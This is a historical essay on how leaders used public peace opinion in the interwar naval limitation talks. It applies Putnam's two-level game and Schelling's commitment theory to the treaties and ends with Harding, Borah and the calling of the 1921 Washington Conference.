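# How leaders used peace opinion in naval arms negotiations between the world wars

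## Naval limitation and peace opinion after the First World War

Between 1921 and 1936 the main naval powers met four times to set limits on their fleets. The United States, Britain and Japan did most of the bargaining, while France and Italy played smaller parts. People at the time called the process disarmament, which overstated it, since the treaties only capped navies. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, no treaty before the first of these had put a working limit on the total tonnage of the great powers' largest warships.

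Many people followed the naval talks because the war had killed millions, a slump had followed it, and warships were among the most expensive things a government could buy. People expressed peace opinion, meaning public support for fewer arms and a lower risk of war, through letters, petitions, votes, meetings and the press. Politicians constantly invoked it, but it is harder to establish whether it influenced them.

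### The building race of 1919–21

The race grew out of American plans from the war years. In December 1915 President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress for ten battleships, six battlecruisers and many smaller ships within five years. He then toured the Midwest to win over sceptical voters. Beiriger (2017), in *Building a Navy ‘Second to None’*, recounts that Wilson told a crowd in St. Louis that the navy ought to be "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". The chairman of the Senate Naval Affairs Committee wrote in alarm, asking what he meant. Wilson replied the same day that the phrase was an indiscretion, and the official printing of the speech has "most adequate" in its place. Congress still passed the Naval Act in August 1916.

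American entry into the war interrupted the work because the navy needed destroyers to fight submarines. Wilson sought to expand the navy again in 1919, proposing more than fifty first-line vessels. According to the U.S. Navy, these would have been enough for the American fleet to surpass the British. Wilson argued that a country outside the League of Nations would have to arm itself against rival powers.

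Japanese admirals answered with a plan for eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, a magazine history in The National Interest, puts the Japanese naval budget at about 85 million yen in 1915 and 484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. American planners saw this as aggression. In *Peace And Disarmament*, Fanning (1994) cites another scholar's observation that these planners seem never to have considered that the Japanese might be building in response to the American programme of 1916.

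In 1920 the British Admiralty proposed a £75 million programme of four battlecruisers and four battleships. According to the naval-history website Navy General Board, the cabinet obstructed the programme for months, ordered the battlecruisers in late 1921, suspended them within days and cancelled them a few months later.

Neither Britain nor Japan could easily afford to keep building warships. British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921 and Japanese output by an estimated 8 per cent or more. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for Japan's naval programme, admitted he was at his "wit's end" over the cost. The United States had the money, but Congress was increasingly reluctant to spend it on ships.

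### What the ships were for, and why ratios mattered

A capital ship was a battleship or battlecruiser, the largest gun-armed warship of the period, meant mainly to fight other capital ships. The treaty of 1922, in the copy at the National Library of New Zealand, counted any warship over 10,000 tons as a capital ship unless it was an aircraft carrier. Before 1914 admirals, politicians and ordinary citizens had mostly believed that national safety depended on these ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties, the war shook that belief. German submarines devastated British merchant shipping, while the battle fleets met only once, indecisively, at Jutland. After the war the American airman Billy Mitchell insisted loudly that bombs could sink a battleship, and such disagreement among experts about a weapon's use makes it easier to bargain away.

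Cruisers were smaller, faster and more versatile than battleships. They scouted for the battle fleet, guarded convoys, hunted enemy merchant ships and laid mines. Britain wanted many of them to protect the trade routes on which it depended for food. The United States had few bases in the Pacific and wanted big cruisers with large fuel tanks and eight-inch guns. The choice of gun made a technical difference, because an eight-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and needed machinery to load it, whereas a sailor could load a 100-pound six-inch shell by hand and so fire faster. The London treaty of 1930 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps) made this a legal distinction between "heavy" cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches and "light" cruisers with smaller ones.

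Negotiators counted fleets in tons because a ship's displacement usually increased with its guns, speed and armour. The 1922 treaty, as printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. Japanese planners had wanted at least 70 per cent of the American figure and got 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

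The admirals had a reason to quarrel for fifteen years over the difference between 60 and 70 per cent. Both navies expected a war in which the American fleet would cross the Pacific to fight near Japan, and the Japanese meant to wear it down on the way. If the whole American fleet came and tonnage alone decided strength, Japan at 60 per cent would have to put two-fifths of that fleet out of action before the main battle could be even. At 70 per cent, it would have to put three-tenths out of action. Braisted explains in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* that American officers wanted to be ready to fight Britain in the Atlantic and Japan in the western Pacific, so they insisted on equality with Britain and a lead of five to three over Japan.

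Parity made less sense for cruisers. Lord Robert Cecil, speaking for Britain in 1926, held that the number of British cruisers depended on the country's overseas commitments and hardly at all on the size of foreign navies. If he was right, a ratio between navies was the wrong basis for limiting cruisers. But newspaper readers could understand a ratio, which was a great political advantage. Campaigners for a larger American navy soon learned to complain that the country had fallen short of the 5:5:3 ratio.

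O'Brien (2017), in *The Washington Treaty era, 1919–1936*, counts four major conferences:

- **Washington, November 1921 to February 1922:** five powers limited their capital ships and aircraft carriers, but left the numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines open.
- **Geneva, 1927:** the United States, Britain and Japan failed to agree on cruisers and signed nothing.
- **London, January to April 1930:** the same three limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with 18, 15 and 12 heavy cruisers respectively, and agreed to start no new capital ships before 1937.
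- **London, December 1935 to March 1936:** Japan walked out on 15 January, and the United States, Britain and France settled for limits on the size and guns of individual ships, without limits on fleets.

### Who wanted fewer ships

Peace opinion was best organized in the United States, which had suffered far less from the war than Europe. Fanning distinguishes a conservative wing of bankers, lawyers and professors from a more crusading one that drew heavily on churches and women's organizations. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the largest of the conservative bodies, preferred quiet visits to officials and funded several of the others. The crusaders included the National Council for the Prevention of War, led by the minister Frederick Libby, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, led by Jane Addams. They printed leaflets, sponsored lectures and pressed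 Congress to cut naval spending.

Peace campaigners had allies who cared more about money. The navy was the largest single item in the federal budget, and most businessmen came to favour limitation because they hoped for lower taxes. Even Charles M. Schwab of Bethlehem Steel, whose company stood to lose orders, approved of the government's policy at the Washington Conference. A British observer remarked that Americans naturally admired a policy that promised them savings, a good conscience or both.

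The big-navy lobby of officers, shipbuilders, leagues, legislators and newspapers opposed the supporters of naval limitation and campaigned for more warships. The Navy League published tables of foreign strength and held an annual Navy Day with bands and speeches. The Hearst newspapers and the *Chicago Tribune* supported the lobby, as did freelance publicists such as William B. Shearer, who was later at the centre of a scandal. The lobby won little at first. A House subcommittee cut the navy's budget for fiscal year 1923 by $100 million and its personnel from 100,000 to 65,000. In 1924 Congress authorized eight cruisers, but its members still hoped that a conference would make them unnecessary.

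In Britain, by contrast, Fanning finds no strong public desire for disarmament in 1921. The League of Nations Union, the largest British peace group, attracted a wide following but cared chiefly about the League, and its establishment connections and poor relations with parts of the Labour party kept it from becoming a political power. The loud demand was for cuts in government spending. Two brothers who owned mass-circulation newspapers, Lord Northcliffe and Lord Rothermere, denounced battleships as waste, and Rothermere attacked the government's "squandermania". The tone annoyed Prime Minister David Lloyd George, but he agreed with the conclusion. He even offered Rothermere the civilian headship of the navy, which Rothermere declined.

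Taxpayers who wanted cheaper government and pacifists who wanted a safer world could both support naval limitation, but their aims diverged when building warships seemed good for the economy. In October 1923 Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin announced new cruisers partly as a remedy for unemployment, and named the naval yards that might build them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, governments had come to believe by the mid-1930s that spending, even on warships, would revive growth. Economic concerns, which had greatly helped the Washington treaty, now worked against limitation.

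In Japan, too, the cost of the navy led some people to support arms limitation. The politician Ozaki Yukio campaigned for arms talks in the press and in the Diet, the Japanese parliament, and influential Tokyo newspapers welcomed the Washington treaties. But the peace societies were weak, and some depended on government money. The largest, the Japanese Peace Society, ran educational programmes for students and members of the Diet. The League of Nations Association of Japan had better contacts because it relied on business donations and official subsidies, including 100,000 yen from the Foreign Ministry in 1924–25. When such a body urged ratification of a treaty that the Foreign Ministry had helped to negotiate, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was expressing its own opinion or the ministry's.

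Fanning traces the weakness of Japanese peace groups to the country's institutions as well as to a habit of deference to authority. American peace groups could try to influence an independent Congress and a free press. British groups could make themselves heard, though ministers often took up their proposals and watered them down. Japanese groups faced limits on free discussion, a weak Diet and, by the late 1920s, press censorship. Fanning therefore classes the Japanese system as "closed and strong". It was strong in that it could resist petitioners, but civilian leaders often had little control over their own officers, since premiers came and went quickly and the armed services could appeal to the emperor over a cabinet's head. Japan's pro-navy societies were small too, probably because naval officers already had the power that such societies seek.

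### How leaders judged opinion before polls

George Gallup founded his American Institute of Public Opinion in 1935, the year the last of the four conferences opened, and *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* dates the emergence of "scientific" polling to the 1936 presidential election. Until then, leaders had to infer what the public thought. Fanning lists four sources that American presidents relied on in the 1920s: newspapers and magazines, especially the New York dailies; letters from friends and well-informed correspondents; hearings, debates and resolutions in Congress; and interest groups. Letters from ordinary citizens went to White House secretaries, who seldom passed them on to the president. Congressmen received large amounts of mail praising peace, so some of this feeling probably reached the White House through them.

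All of these sources were biased. Newspapers gave the views of their owners, and people bought them for many reasons besides the editorials. Some officials tried to study the press systematically. The Hoover Institution's *Hoover (Herbert) subject collection, 1895-2006*, holds analyses from 1928–33 that list newspapers by name and circulation and sort their editorials by type of comment. These analyses measure the press carefully, but they are little evidence of what readers who skipped the editorials thought.

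Petitions and telegrams represented only the people who sent them, often at an organization's prompting. Eisinger (2003), in *The Evolution of Presidential Polling*, quotes a warning by Gallup and his co-author Saul Forbes Rae that a worried legislator might mistake such "noise and clamor" for public opinion. Gallup had a commercial interest in polling, but the warning was sound. Large numbers of responses did not guarantee accuracy either. In 1928 a huge postal straw poll by the magazine *Literary Digest* showed Herbert Hoover winning Massachusetts and Rhode Island by two to one, but he lost both states.

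Votes in a legislature at least committed members to a position, but they did not show why members took it. When Congress voted overwhelmingly in 1921 for Senator William Borah's resolution in favour of a naval conference, a member could have been voting for peace, for lower taxes or for his own re-election. It is also unclear how many people "the public" included. Fanning puts the attentive public, those who followed foreign affairs, at 5 to 10 per cent of Americans, with a "middle mass" of perhaps 75 per cent who took an interest now and then. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody in the 1920s could have checked them.

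Claims that "the public demanded" a treaty usually rest on the word of people who had an interest in making them. In December 1920, President-elect Warren Harding called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine", but within a year he opened the first conference to shrink navies. According to The National Interest, Congress and popular feeling forced him to act. According to the U.S. Navy, he saw a popular cause and a chance to build political capital by championing it. Both accounts can be partly true. Even if opinion surveys from the time existed, they would not settle the question, because they would show what people wanted but not why Harding acted.

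When governments spoke in the name of peace between 1921 and 1936, they may have been following public opinion or mobilizing it. A government follows opinion when it adopts a policy because people demand it, whereas mobilizing opinion means rousing people for a policy that leaders already want, perhaps to press a foreign rival or to overrule an admiral at home. Private papers can help distinguish the two because they sometimes show what a leader wanted before the petitions arrived. The order of events shows whether a campaign came before or after a policy, and account books show who paid for the campaign. Historians can also ask whether opinion changed the range of agreements that a country would accept, which bargaining theorists call its win-set.

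## How public opinion can serve a negotiator

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, built a theory of how governments bargain around the win-set. He started from the 1978 economic summit at Bonn, where West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product and the United States promised to end controls on its oil prices. Officials in Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's own office already wanted the stimulus but could not get it past the finance ministry, the bankers and a coalition partner. Schmidt privately favoured it too, but he kept up a show of reluctance and, as Putnam puts it, "let himself be pushed" into it by other governments. Putnam thinks that neither the foreign pressure nor the support inside Germany would have been enough alone.

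### Putnam's two tables

Putnam pictures a national leader sitting at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with party figures, legislators, officials, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. A concession that makes sense at the foreign table may be ruinous at the domestic one. The leader can tell the two groups somewhat different stories for a while, but the government must eventually either scrap a battleship or keep it.

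Putnam divides the process into two stages for analysis. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and each side's constituents then accept or reject it. In practice the stages overlap, because negotiators who expect a rejection at home will change their terms or give up before any vote.

Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home, formal or informal, that an agreement needs before it can take effect. A two-thirds vote of the American Senate counts, and so does the cooperation of trade unions with an austerity programme that their government has promised to foreign lenders. Ratification need not be democratic, and one of his examples is the Japanese military's role in it in 1930.

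His one firm rule is that both countries must accept the same text. A legislature that amends the agreement has in effect rejected it, unless the other side consents to the change. Constituents therefore compare the agreement with having no agreement, not with their ideal treaty, and their judgment depends heavily on what they expect if the talks fail. A taxpayer who dreads a building race will accept a mediocre treaty, and a shipbuilder who would profit from the race will find fault with a good one. The more constituents can live with failure, the smaller the win-set. Demanding voting rules also shrink it, because a government that needs two-thirds of a chamber can sign fewer treaties than one that needs half.

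A large win-set makes a treaty possible when it overlaps with the other country's, as it probably will. Without an overlap, there is no treaty that both countries would ratify. But a large win-set also weakens a negotiator, because a rival who knows that the negotiator's constituents would accept poor terms has little reason to offer better ones. A negotiator with a small win-set can reply that he would gladly agree but could never get the proposal accepted at home. Putnam cites an experienced British diplomat who thought this was the natural way to open a tough negotiation.

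A small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, when a government breaks its word because it could not secure ratification. This can be hard to tell from outside from voluntary defection, or deliberate cheating, and a cheat has every reason to blame his parliament. Either way, a rival who doubts that a leader can deliver will ask for more in return or refuse to sign. A negotiator would ideally persuade the rival that his own constituents are certain to ratify the terms on the table but would reject anything slightly more generous to the other side. Putnam calls this a "kinky" win-set.

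Putnam at first treats leaders as honest brokers with no opinions of their own, then drops this assumption. A leader may want an agreement because it will be popular, because it will help him defeat domestic opponents, or because he thinks it good for the country. He may also dislike an agreement that his constituents would accept, and his opposition is usually enough to block it. Putnam's example is the Treaty of Versailles. Perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted it with reservations in 1919, and the other main signatories could have lived with those reservations, but President Wilson refused to accept them. Wilson had toured the country to rouse support for the treaty, so the episode also shows that a leader can campaign hard for public support and still lose.

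Foreign pressure can also change opinion at home, which Putnam calls reverberation. A statement from abroad may win over the undecided or encourage a minority that had given up. It may also produce a backlash, especially if people see the foreign government as an adversary. Putnam thinks backlash is rarer, since governments usually keep quiet when they expect it. He also thinks such persuasion works better between countries with close relations, and better in economic talks than in military ones, which are both reasons for caution in applying the idea to naval conferences.

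### Schelling on the strength of being unable to concede

The idea that constraints help a negotiator is older than Putnam's article; the economist Thomas Schelling had set it out by 1960. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates it with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. If he simply says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller will not believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would now really refuse to pay more, and a seller who can see the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

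Governments cannot easily place such bets, but public opinion can serve the same purpose. Schelling observes that national representatives often seem to use public statements to arouse "a public opinion that permits no concessions". He compares them with union officials who intend to demand $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60. The officials tell their members that the company can afford $2, and even that negotiators who got much less would be incompetent. They can then truthfully tell the company that if they accepted $1.60, they would lose their jobs or start a strike they could not stop.

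A public commitment helps a negotiator only if his rival notices it and believes it. Both the opening demand and the final result must also be public, because nobody can accuse a leader of retreating from a figure he never announced. A rival can weaken the commitment by insisting on secrecy, or by adding new subjects to the talks until the outcome is hard to compare with the original demand. If the rival can also arouse his own public, both sides can end up in positions that neither can abandon.

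### An example with numbers

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating over cruisers, and the possible treaties lie on a line from 0, the best for A, to 100, the best for B. A's constituents would ratify anything up to 65, and B's would ratify anything from 35 upward. Suppose also that the negotiators always settle at the midpoint of the overlap. Real negotiators follow no such rule, but it makes the effect of each move easy to see. The numbers are invented, but the sequence of moves resembles a diagram of Putnam's in which one country gains by narrowing its win-set (the range of treaties its constituents would ratify) and then narrows it too far.

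| Situation | A would ratify | B would ratify | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither leader has made a public commitment | 0–65 | 35–100 | 35–65 | Treaty at 50 |
| A's leader ties his hands at 45 | 0–45 | 35–100 | 35–45 | Treaty at 40 |
| B's leader also ties his hands, at 55 | 0–45 | 55–100 | None | No treaty |

In the second row, A's leader has told a cheering crowd that he will resign rather than accept anything above 45. He gains ten points, although A's ships, money and real needs are unchanged. B's delegates dislike a treaty at 40, but their constituents prefer it to failure. The third row is worse for everyone, because both countries would have ratified a treaty at 50 before the speeches, but now the most that A can give is ten points short of the least that B can take.

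If B's leader hears about A's commitment in time, he has good reason not to make his own at 55. He might choose 42 instead and leave a little room for a treaty. The danger is greatest when both leaders speak at about the same time, or when one does not believe the other. Schelling compares the problem to two bargainers whose final offers cross in the post.

Real leaders also do not know the limits of the win-sets. Each has an incentive to make his own look small, and Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other countries. A rival may therefore accept an invented constraint or dismiss a real one as the usual complaint.

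### Why peace opinion looks like a handicap

In the example, A's leader gains because people at home would punish him for giving way. Peace campaigners threaten instead to punish a leader for coming home without a treaty. Suppose a large peace campaign in A persuades people to ratify anything up to 85 instead of 65. The overlap now runs from 35 to 85, and the halfway point moves from 50 to 60. This makes a treaty more likely, but on worse terms for A.

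Putnam argues that the other side gains leverage when constituents want an agreement more than their leader does and could throw him out for refusing one. He thinks that American discontent over the Vietnam War affected the Paris settlement in this way. If getting good terms from foreigners were all that mattered, a president in the 1920s should have found the Navy League a more useful ally than the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. He could have told the British that the Navy League's supporters would never accept another British cruiser.

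Leaders nevertheless had at least four reasons to encourage peace opinion. It could help them overrule opponents at home, commit themselves to a published figure, reach the rival's public, or blame someone else for failure. Leaders often combined these uses in a single speech, but they work differently and leave different evidence.

#### Overruling opponents at home

Suppose the public in A would accept a treaty anywhere up to 65, but the admirals and their allies in the legislature can block anything above 30. B's win-set begins at 35, so no treaty is possible. If a peace campaign makes it too dangerous for legislators to side with the admirals, A's limit rises to 65, and the two sides can agree on anything from 35 to 65. A's leader loses a constraint he might have used against B, but this is a good exchange if he wanted the treaty more than the last few points of advantage.

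There is no puzzle in this case, because the leader wants a wider win-set. Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, calls this tactic "cutting slack", in contrast to tying one's hands, and argues that leaders generally prefer it because domestic politics matters more to them. International talks help them by changing who controls the agenda, how a country makes the decision, who has the information, and which arguments sound legitimate. For instance, a legislature can usually only accept or reject a signed treaty, because reopening the talks would be slow and risky.

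Moravcsik's four cases all come from European integration, where ministers gained much of their freedom by bargaining in private. A leader who appeals to peace opinion gives up some of that privacy, and the public may learn enough to make demands of its own. Leaders can also get around opponents more quietly. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) describes dovish presidents who escape domestic constraints by making deals with other members of the political elite. Historians of the naval treaties should therefore look for private bargains with admirals and senators before they credit public opinion.

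#### Fixing one's position to a published figure

Peace opinion can also limit what a leader can concede, provided that the public objects to some concessions more than to others. A naval treaty settles both the total size of the fleets and each country's share of it. People who want fewer warships may not care much whether Japan gets 60 or 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but they will probably notice if the totals go up. A leader who publishes a low total and wins public approval for it can tell a rival who wants more ships that he dare not accept a higher one. Peace campaigners then make his refusal credible, as the union members do for the officials in Schelling's example.

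The figures in a proposal have to be simple enough for newspapers to print and readers to remember. Putnam, following Schelling, notes that an obvious solution such as an equal split is easier to win support for at home, which makes a negotiator more believable when he says he can go no further. The best-known naval example is the American proposal of November 1921, which was made in public on the conference's opening day and named the ships to be scrapped. The tactic is weaker when the rival accepts the total and asks only for a larger share, because a public that mainly wants peace gives its leader little excuse for refusing.

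#### Reaching the rival's public

A's leader is in a stronger position when the public in B wants peace, though the same opinion at home weakens him. If his speech persuades people in B to accept anything from 15 upward, rather than from 35 upward, the overlap grows to 15–65 and the halfway point falls to 40. A gains as much as it did by committing itself to accept no more than 45, without the same risk of deadlock.

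But people in A can read the speech too. If it raises A's limit to 85 while lowering B's to 15, the halfway point is back at 50. A treaty is then much more likely, but neither side has improved its terms. Whether A gains depends on which public the speech moves more, and that depends partly on institutions. NIPP (2025), an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, argues that disarmament campaigns are much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. The argument suits its general position but is plausible, because a government that controls its press can keep a foreign appeal from its citizens or present it as an insult. Kaarbo (2001), in *The domestic politics of international negotiations*, analysed a set of existing case studies of two-level games and found that state structure affects how these games work, though not always as scholars had expected. American appeals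 to opinion in Britain, with its free press and elected parliament, therefore had better prospects than the same appeals in Japan.

#### Placing blame for failure

A leader can also use a public offer to make refusal politically damaging for the other side. Schelling points out that once one side has made a firm and final offer, responsibility for the outcome rests with the other. If people in B will blame their own government for wrecking the talks, that government loses more from failure and has reason to accept worse terms. This can happen even if people in B don't like the terms, as long as they would dislike their leader for turning them down.

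Unlike the other uses, blaming the rival can benefit a leader even if there is no treaty. A leader who expects the talks to fail can make an offer that sounds generous, wait for the refusal, and present himself at home as the friend of peace. Blame may therefore not help the two sides agree, because although it presses the rival to settle, a leader confident of escaping it has less reason to settle himself. Private evidence that he expected or hoped for a refusal would suggest that he made the offer to impress the public.

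### Whether publics punish a retreat

Tying one's hands works only if backing down would bring a leader a penalty at home, which political scientists call an "audience cost". Most of their work on the subject concerns threats of war, and they usually argue that a public threat reveals how determined a leader is. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009) show with a mathematical model that public commitments can bring leverage even when each side already knows all about the other. They had suggested in 2005 that voters might punish retreats so that their leader could bargain from a stronger position. In the 2009 model, war becomes a possible outcome when both leaders commit themselves, which gives them a reason to talk in secret. The risk at a naval conference is milder and appears in the third row of the table.

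*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) examines the "Schelling conjecture", the claim that domestic constraints strengthen negotiators, in a model where forward-looking voters choose between candidates. In the model, a hawk's bargaining advantage can lead him to reject deals that would benefit both countries and, in extreme cases, to accept worse terms than a dove would.

The experimental evidence on whether the public punishes leaders is mixed. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy, Poast and Wallace asked survey respondents about a president who either threatened to enter a conflict and stayed out, or promised to stay out and went in. Respondents punished both kinds of inconsistency, but punished abandoning a threat more heavily. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) reports that earlier research had consistently found that people, whichever party they support, disapprove of leaders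 who endanger the country's reputation. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the related belief that leaders who compromise must lose approval, and tests ways they might avoid the loss. If such ways exist, a leader has more freedom to compromise than he tells the rival.

Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, ask when citizens benefit from punishing a leader. In their model, citizens do best if they always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. Whether they should punish a leader for backing down instead of going to war depends on the existing situation and the losses a war would bring. By analogy, a leader who publishes his own demand should have more to fear from retreating than one who has only resisted someone else's.

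Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, doubts that governments tie their hands at all when they make threats. He argues that they prefer to stay flexible, because a commitment they cannot escape might drag them into a war they do not want. American and Soviet alliance treaties, for example, all contained language that let a signatory stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. His argument is strongest where a mistake would be catastrophic. A failed naval conference wastes money and goodwill, but leaders can call another one, so they may be more willing to risk a public commitment over cruisers than over war. Still, Reiter's cases, like Moravcsik's, make it unwise to assume that a leader who spoke boldly in public meant to bind himself, since he may have chosen words that left him a way out.

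None of this can measure how angry American or Japanese newspaper readers would have been about giving up a cruiser in 1922 or 1930. But leaders' beliefs about this anger may have mattered more in bargaining than the anger itself. A leader who feared punishment would resist a concession even if his fear was exaggerated, and a rival who shared his belief would stop asking for the concession.

### Knopf's objection

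In most of these models the public plays a passive role, limiting what a leader can sign, punishing him if he retreats, or responding when he appeals to it. Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, objects that research on arms control had mostly treated domestic politics either as a set of constraints that explained why cooperation failed, or as a public that was "purely reactive" to leaders who used foreign agreements to ease their troubles at home. Neither approach allowed for citizens who organize first and change what the government wants.

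He tested the point on American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. A statistical analysis that accounted for several possible influences showed that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of decisions to seek arms control. He also studied in detail the protests against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s, against anti-ballistic missiles in the late 1960s, and for a freeze on nuclear arsenals in the 1980s.

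Knopf (2018) reports in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that President Ronald Reagan's administration had meant to put off new talks with the Soviet Union until it had modernized its weapons. Under pressure from the nuclear freeze movement, it began talks earlier and hurried to prepare proposals, though it never adopted the freeze. President Dwight Eisenhower was more willing to discuss arms control but preferred other ideas, such as his "Atoms for Peace" plan. Protest in the United States and abroad convinced his administration that ending nuclear tests had to come first. Knopf found that protesters had little influence on the details once serious negotiations had begun. They became important again when a treaty needed ratification and they could help a sympathetic president win over the Senate.

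Knopf took part in the freeze protests as a student and later worked as an intern against the MX missile, but he found that movements barely affected the contents of treaties. An activist would not have hoped for that finding, which makes his conclusions more believable. However, they cover only one country and only organized protest, which is just one form of opinion. Few citizens could follow the warheads and missile ranges that Cold War negotiators dealt with, whereas anyone could follow a ratio of 5:5:3. Interwar opinion might therefore have influenced the details of treaties more than Knopf's protesters did.

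If his pattern holds for the 1920s, the public should have had the most influence on the decision to hold a conference and on the vote afterwards, and the least on the tonnages negotiated in between. So the same government could have followed opinion at one stage and mobilized it at another. For example, a president might call a conference because voters and Congress demanded one, and arrive with a plan to use their enthusiasm against the British.

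### Telling following from mobilizing

A policy adopted before a public campaign can still be a response to opinion, because politicians try to guess what voters will want, and a shrewd one may act before the petitions arrive. Which came first is the easiest thing to establish, but dates alone are weak evidence of whether opinion influenced the policy.

Schmidt's case at Bonn shows why private papers are needed, since someone who had read only his speeches would have concluded that foreigners had forced him to act. For a naval treaty, the useful documents are letters, diaries and cabinet records from before the public campaign, especially those that mention a figure. If a leader wrote down the terms he wanted and later told foreigners that the public would accept nothing else, he was probably mobilizing opinion or at least using it. People can flatter themselves in diaries and memoirs, so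 these need to be checked against the papers of colleagues and opponents.

It also helps to know who began the publicity, not only who paid for it. Leaks, advance copies of speeches and private requests for letters of support suggest that officials were at work, but they do not prove that the public feeling was false. Officials who arrange a meeting still need people who are willing to come, and a government often chooses to stir up an opinion because it has noticed that some people already hold it.

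It is easiest to tell whether a leader is following public opinion or mobilizing it when the public wants deeper cuts than he does. A leader who is following opinion should move towards deeper cuts as demand for them grows. A leader who has roused opinion in support of a particular treaty needs only enough enthusiasm to carry it, since people who have learned to expect greater reductions may reject a compromise. Putnam warns that rallying constituents can change their attitudes for good and make ratification harder later. A leader who is mobilizing opinion will therefore try to calm the public, perhaps by praising patience and warning against extreme proposals. If he does so after months of encouraging people to speak up, he has probably been mobilizing them. The inference is weaker if his admirals had meanwhile threatened to resign, because a leader who sincerely wanted to follow the public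 might then have been unable to offer deeper cuts.

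## Harding, Hughes and the public proposal of November 1921

In December 1920 Senator William Borah of Idaho proposed that the United States invite Britain and Japan to a naval conference. Borah was a Republican who had helped keep his country out of the League of Nations. Wilson had warned that a United States outside the League would have to arm itself, and Borah wanted to prove him wrong. Borah asked the three countries to cut their building programmes by half, according to Thomas Buckley in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994).

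Wilson's navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, was meanwhile asking a House committee for $600 million. The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920) quotes his view that even considering a five-year pause was a "blunder worse than a crime". The student newspaper preferred Borah's plan because it answered Japan's objection that it could hardly limit its fleet while the United States, outside the League, remained free to enlarge its own.

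### Congress against the president

Harding took office in March 1921 and tried to stop Borah's proposal. On 4 May the Senate Naval Committee rejected it in deference to the president's wishes, according to the history blog JFK+50's *President Will Not Be Embarrassed by the House* (2021). The full Senate then passed it unanimously as an amendment to the navy bill. On 27 May the House majority leader, Frank Mondell, confirmed after talking with Harding that the president still opposed it, according to the same blog's *President Harding Opposed to Borah Proposal* (2021).

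On 6 June the House foreign affairs committee tried to replace the demand with a substitute endorsing Harding's own "declared purpose" of calling a conference. *Joint Resolution Reported to House Displaces Borah Amendment*, a newspaper report, records that every Republican on the committee voted for the substitute and that the Democrats opposed it or voted "present". The House nevertheless accepted Senator Borah's amendment by 330 votes to 4. New Zealand readers received the result by cable in early July, beside an item headed *Longing for Peace*. The text that Congress adopted asked only that building programmes be "substantially reduced", without Borah's figure of one half. Hughes issued the invitations in August.

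The public campaign and both votes came before the conference, which suggests that Harding followed the public and Congress, though he had not been hostile to the idea. Buckley notes that during the 1920 election Harding had suggested that nations might meet from time to time to discuss common problems, and had thought disarmament a good subject for the first meeting. In the spring of 1921 he may have objected less to a conference than to Congress ordering him to hold one, with Borah taking the credit. The House substitute, which would have given Harding the credit, fits that reading.

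The demand also came from outside Congress. Raza (2022), in *Reporting the Battle for Peace*, an undergraduate thesis that draws on newspapers and the private papers of American officials, notes that church activists campaigned extensively through the press. Borah made an argument that had little to do with pacifism. In *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament*, in September 1921, he warned that the Germans might yet dominate Europe's economy because defeat had freed them from the cost of armaments that the victors still carried. Buckley thinks that organized pacifism was then at its height but that most people cared mainly about taxes.

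The Senate's vote also had an effect abroad. On 30 May, Joseph Kenworthy, a member of the House of Commons, cited it when he asked Lloyd George to stop spending on new warships until its results were clear. Lloyd George replied that no invitation had yet arrived, according to Hansard (1921), the record of British parliamentary debates. The exchange is a small example, not of Harding's making, of what Putnam calls reverberation.

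Some American naval men suspected that Britain had instead influenced the United States. A member of the conference's advisory committee, in a critical account that the U.S. Naval Institute later published, recalled that naval intelligence had warned of British propaganda for disarmament in the winter of 1921. He concluded that Britain had brought about the conference to get rid of a rival fleet. He offered little evidence beyond the warning and the fact that Britain benefited. The theory is hard to believe, because British files show that officials in London spent the autumn wondering what the Americans wanted.

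### What Harding wanted from a conference

Buckley sets out five courses open to Harding. He could finish the ships of the 1916 programme and fortify American islands in the Pacific; finish the ships but not fortify the islands; stop building and ask for nothing in return; join the Anglo-Japanese alliance; or give up the unfinished ships in exchange for limits on the other two navies. Congress would probably have refused the money for the first two. Stopping without a treaty would have pleased taxpayers but left Britain and Japan free to build, and the Senate would have rejected an alliance as it had rejected the League. The last course was attractive because Harding would be giving up ships he might never have been able to finish. Buckley estimates that if all three countries had completed their programmes, the ratio of American, British and Japanese capital ship tonnage in 1928 would have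 been 10:11:9.

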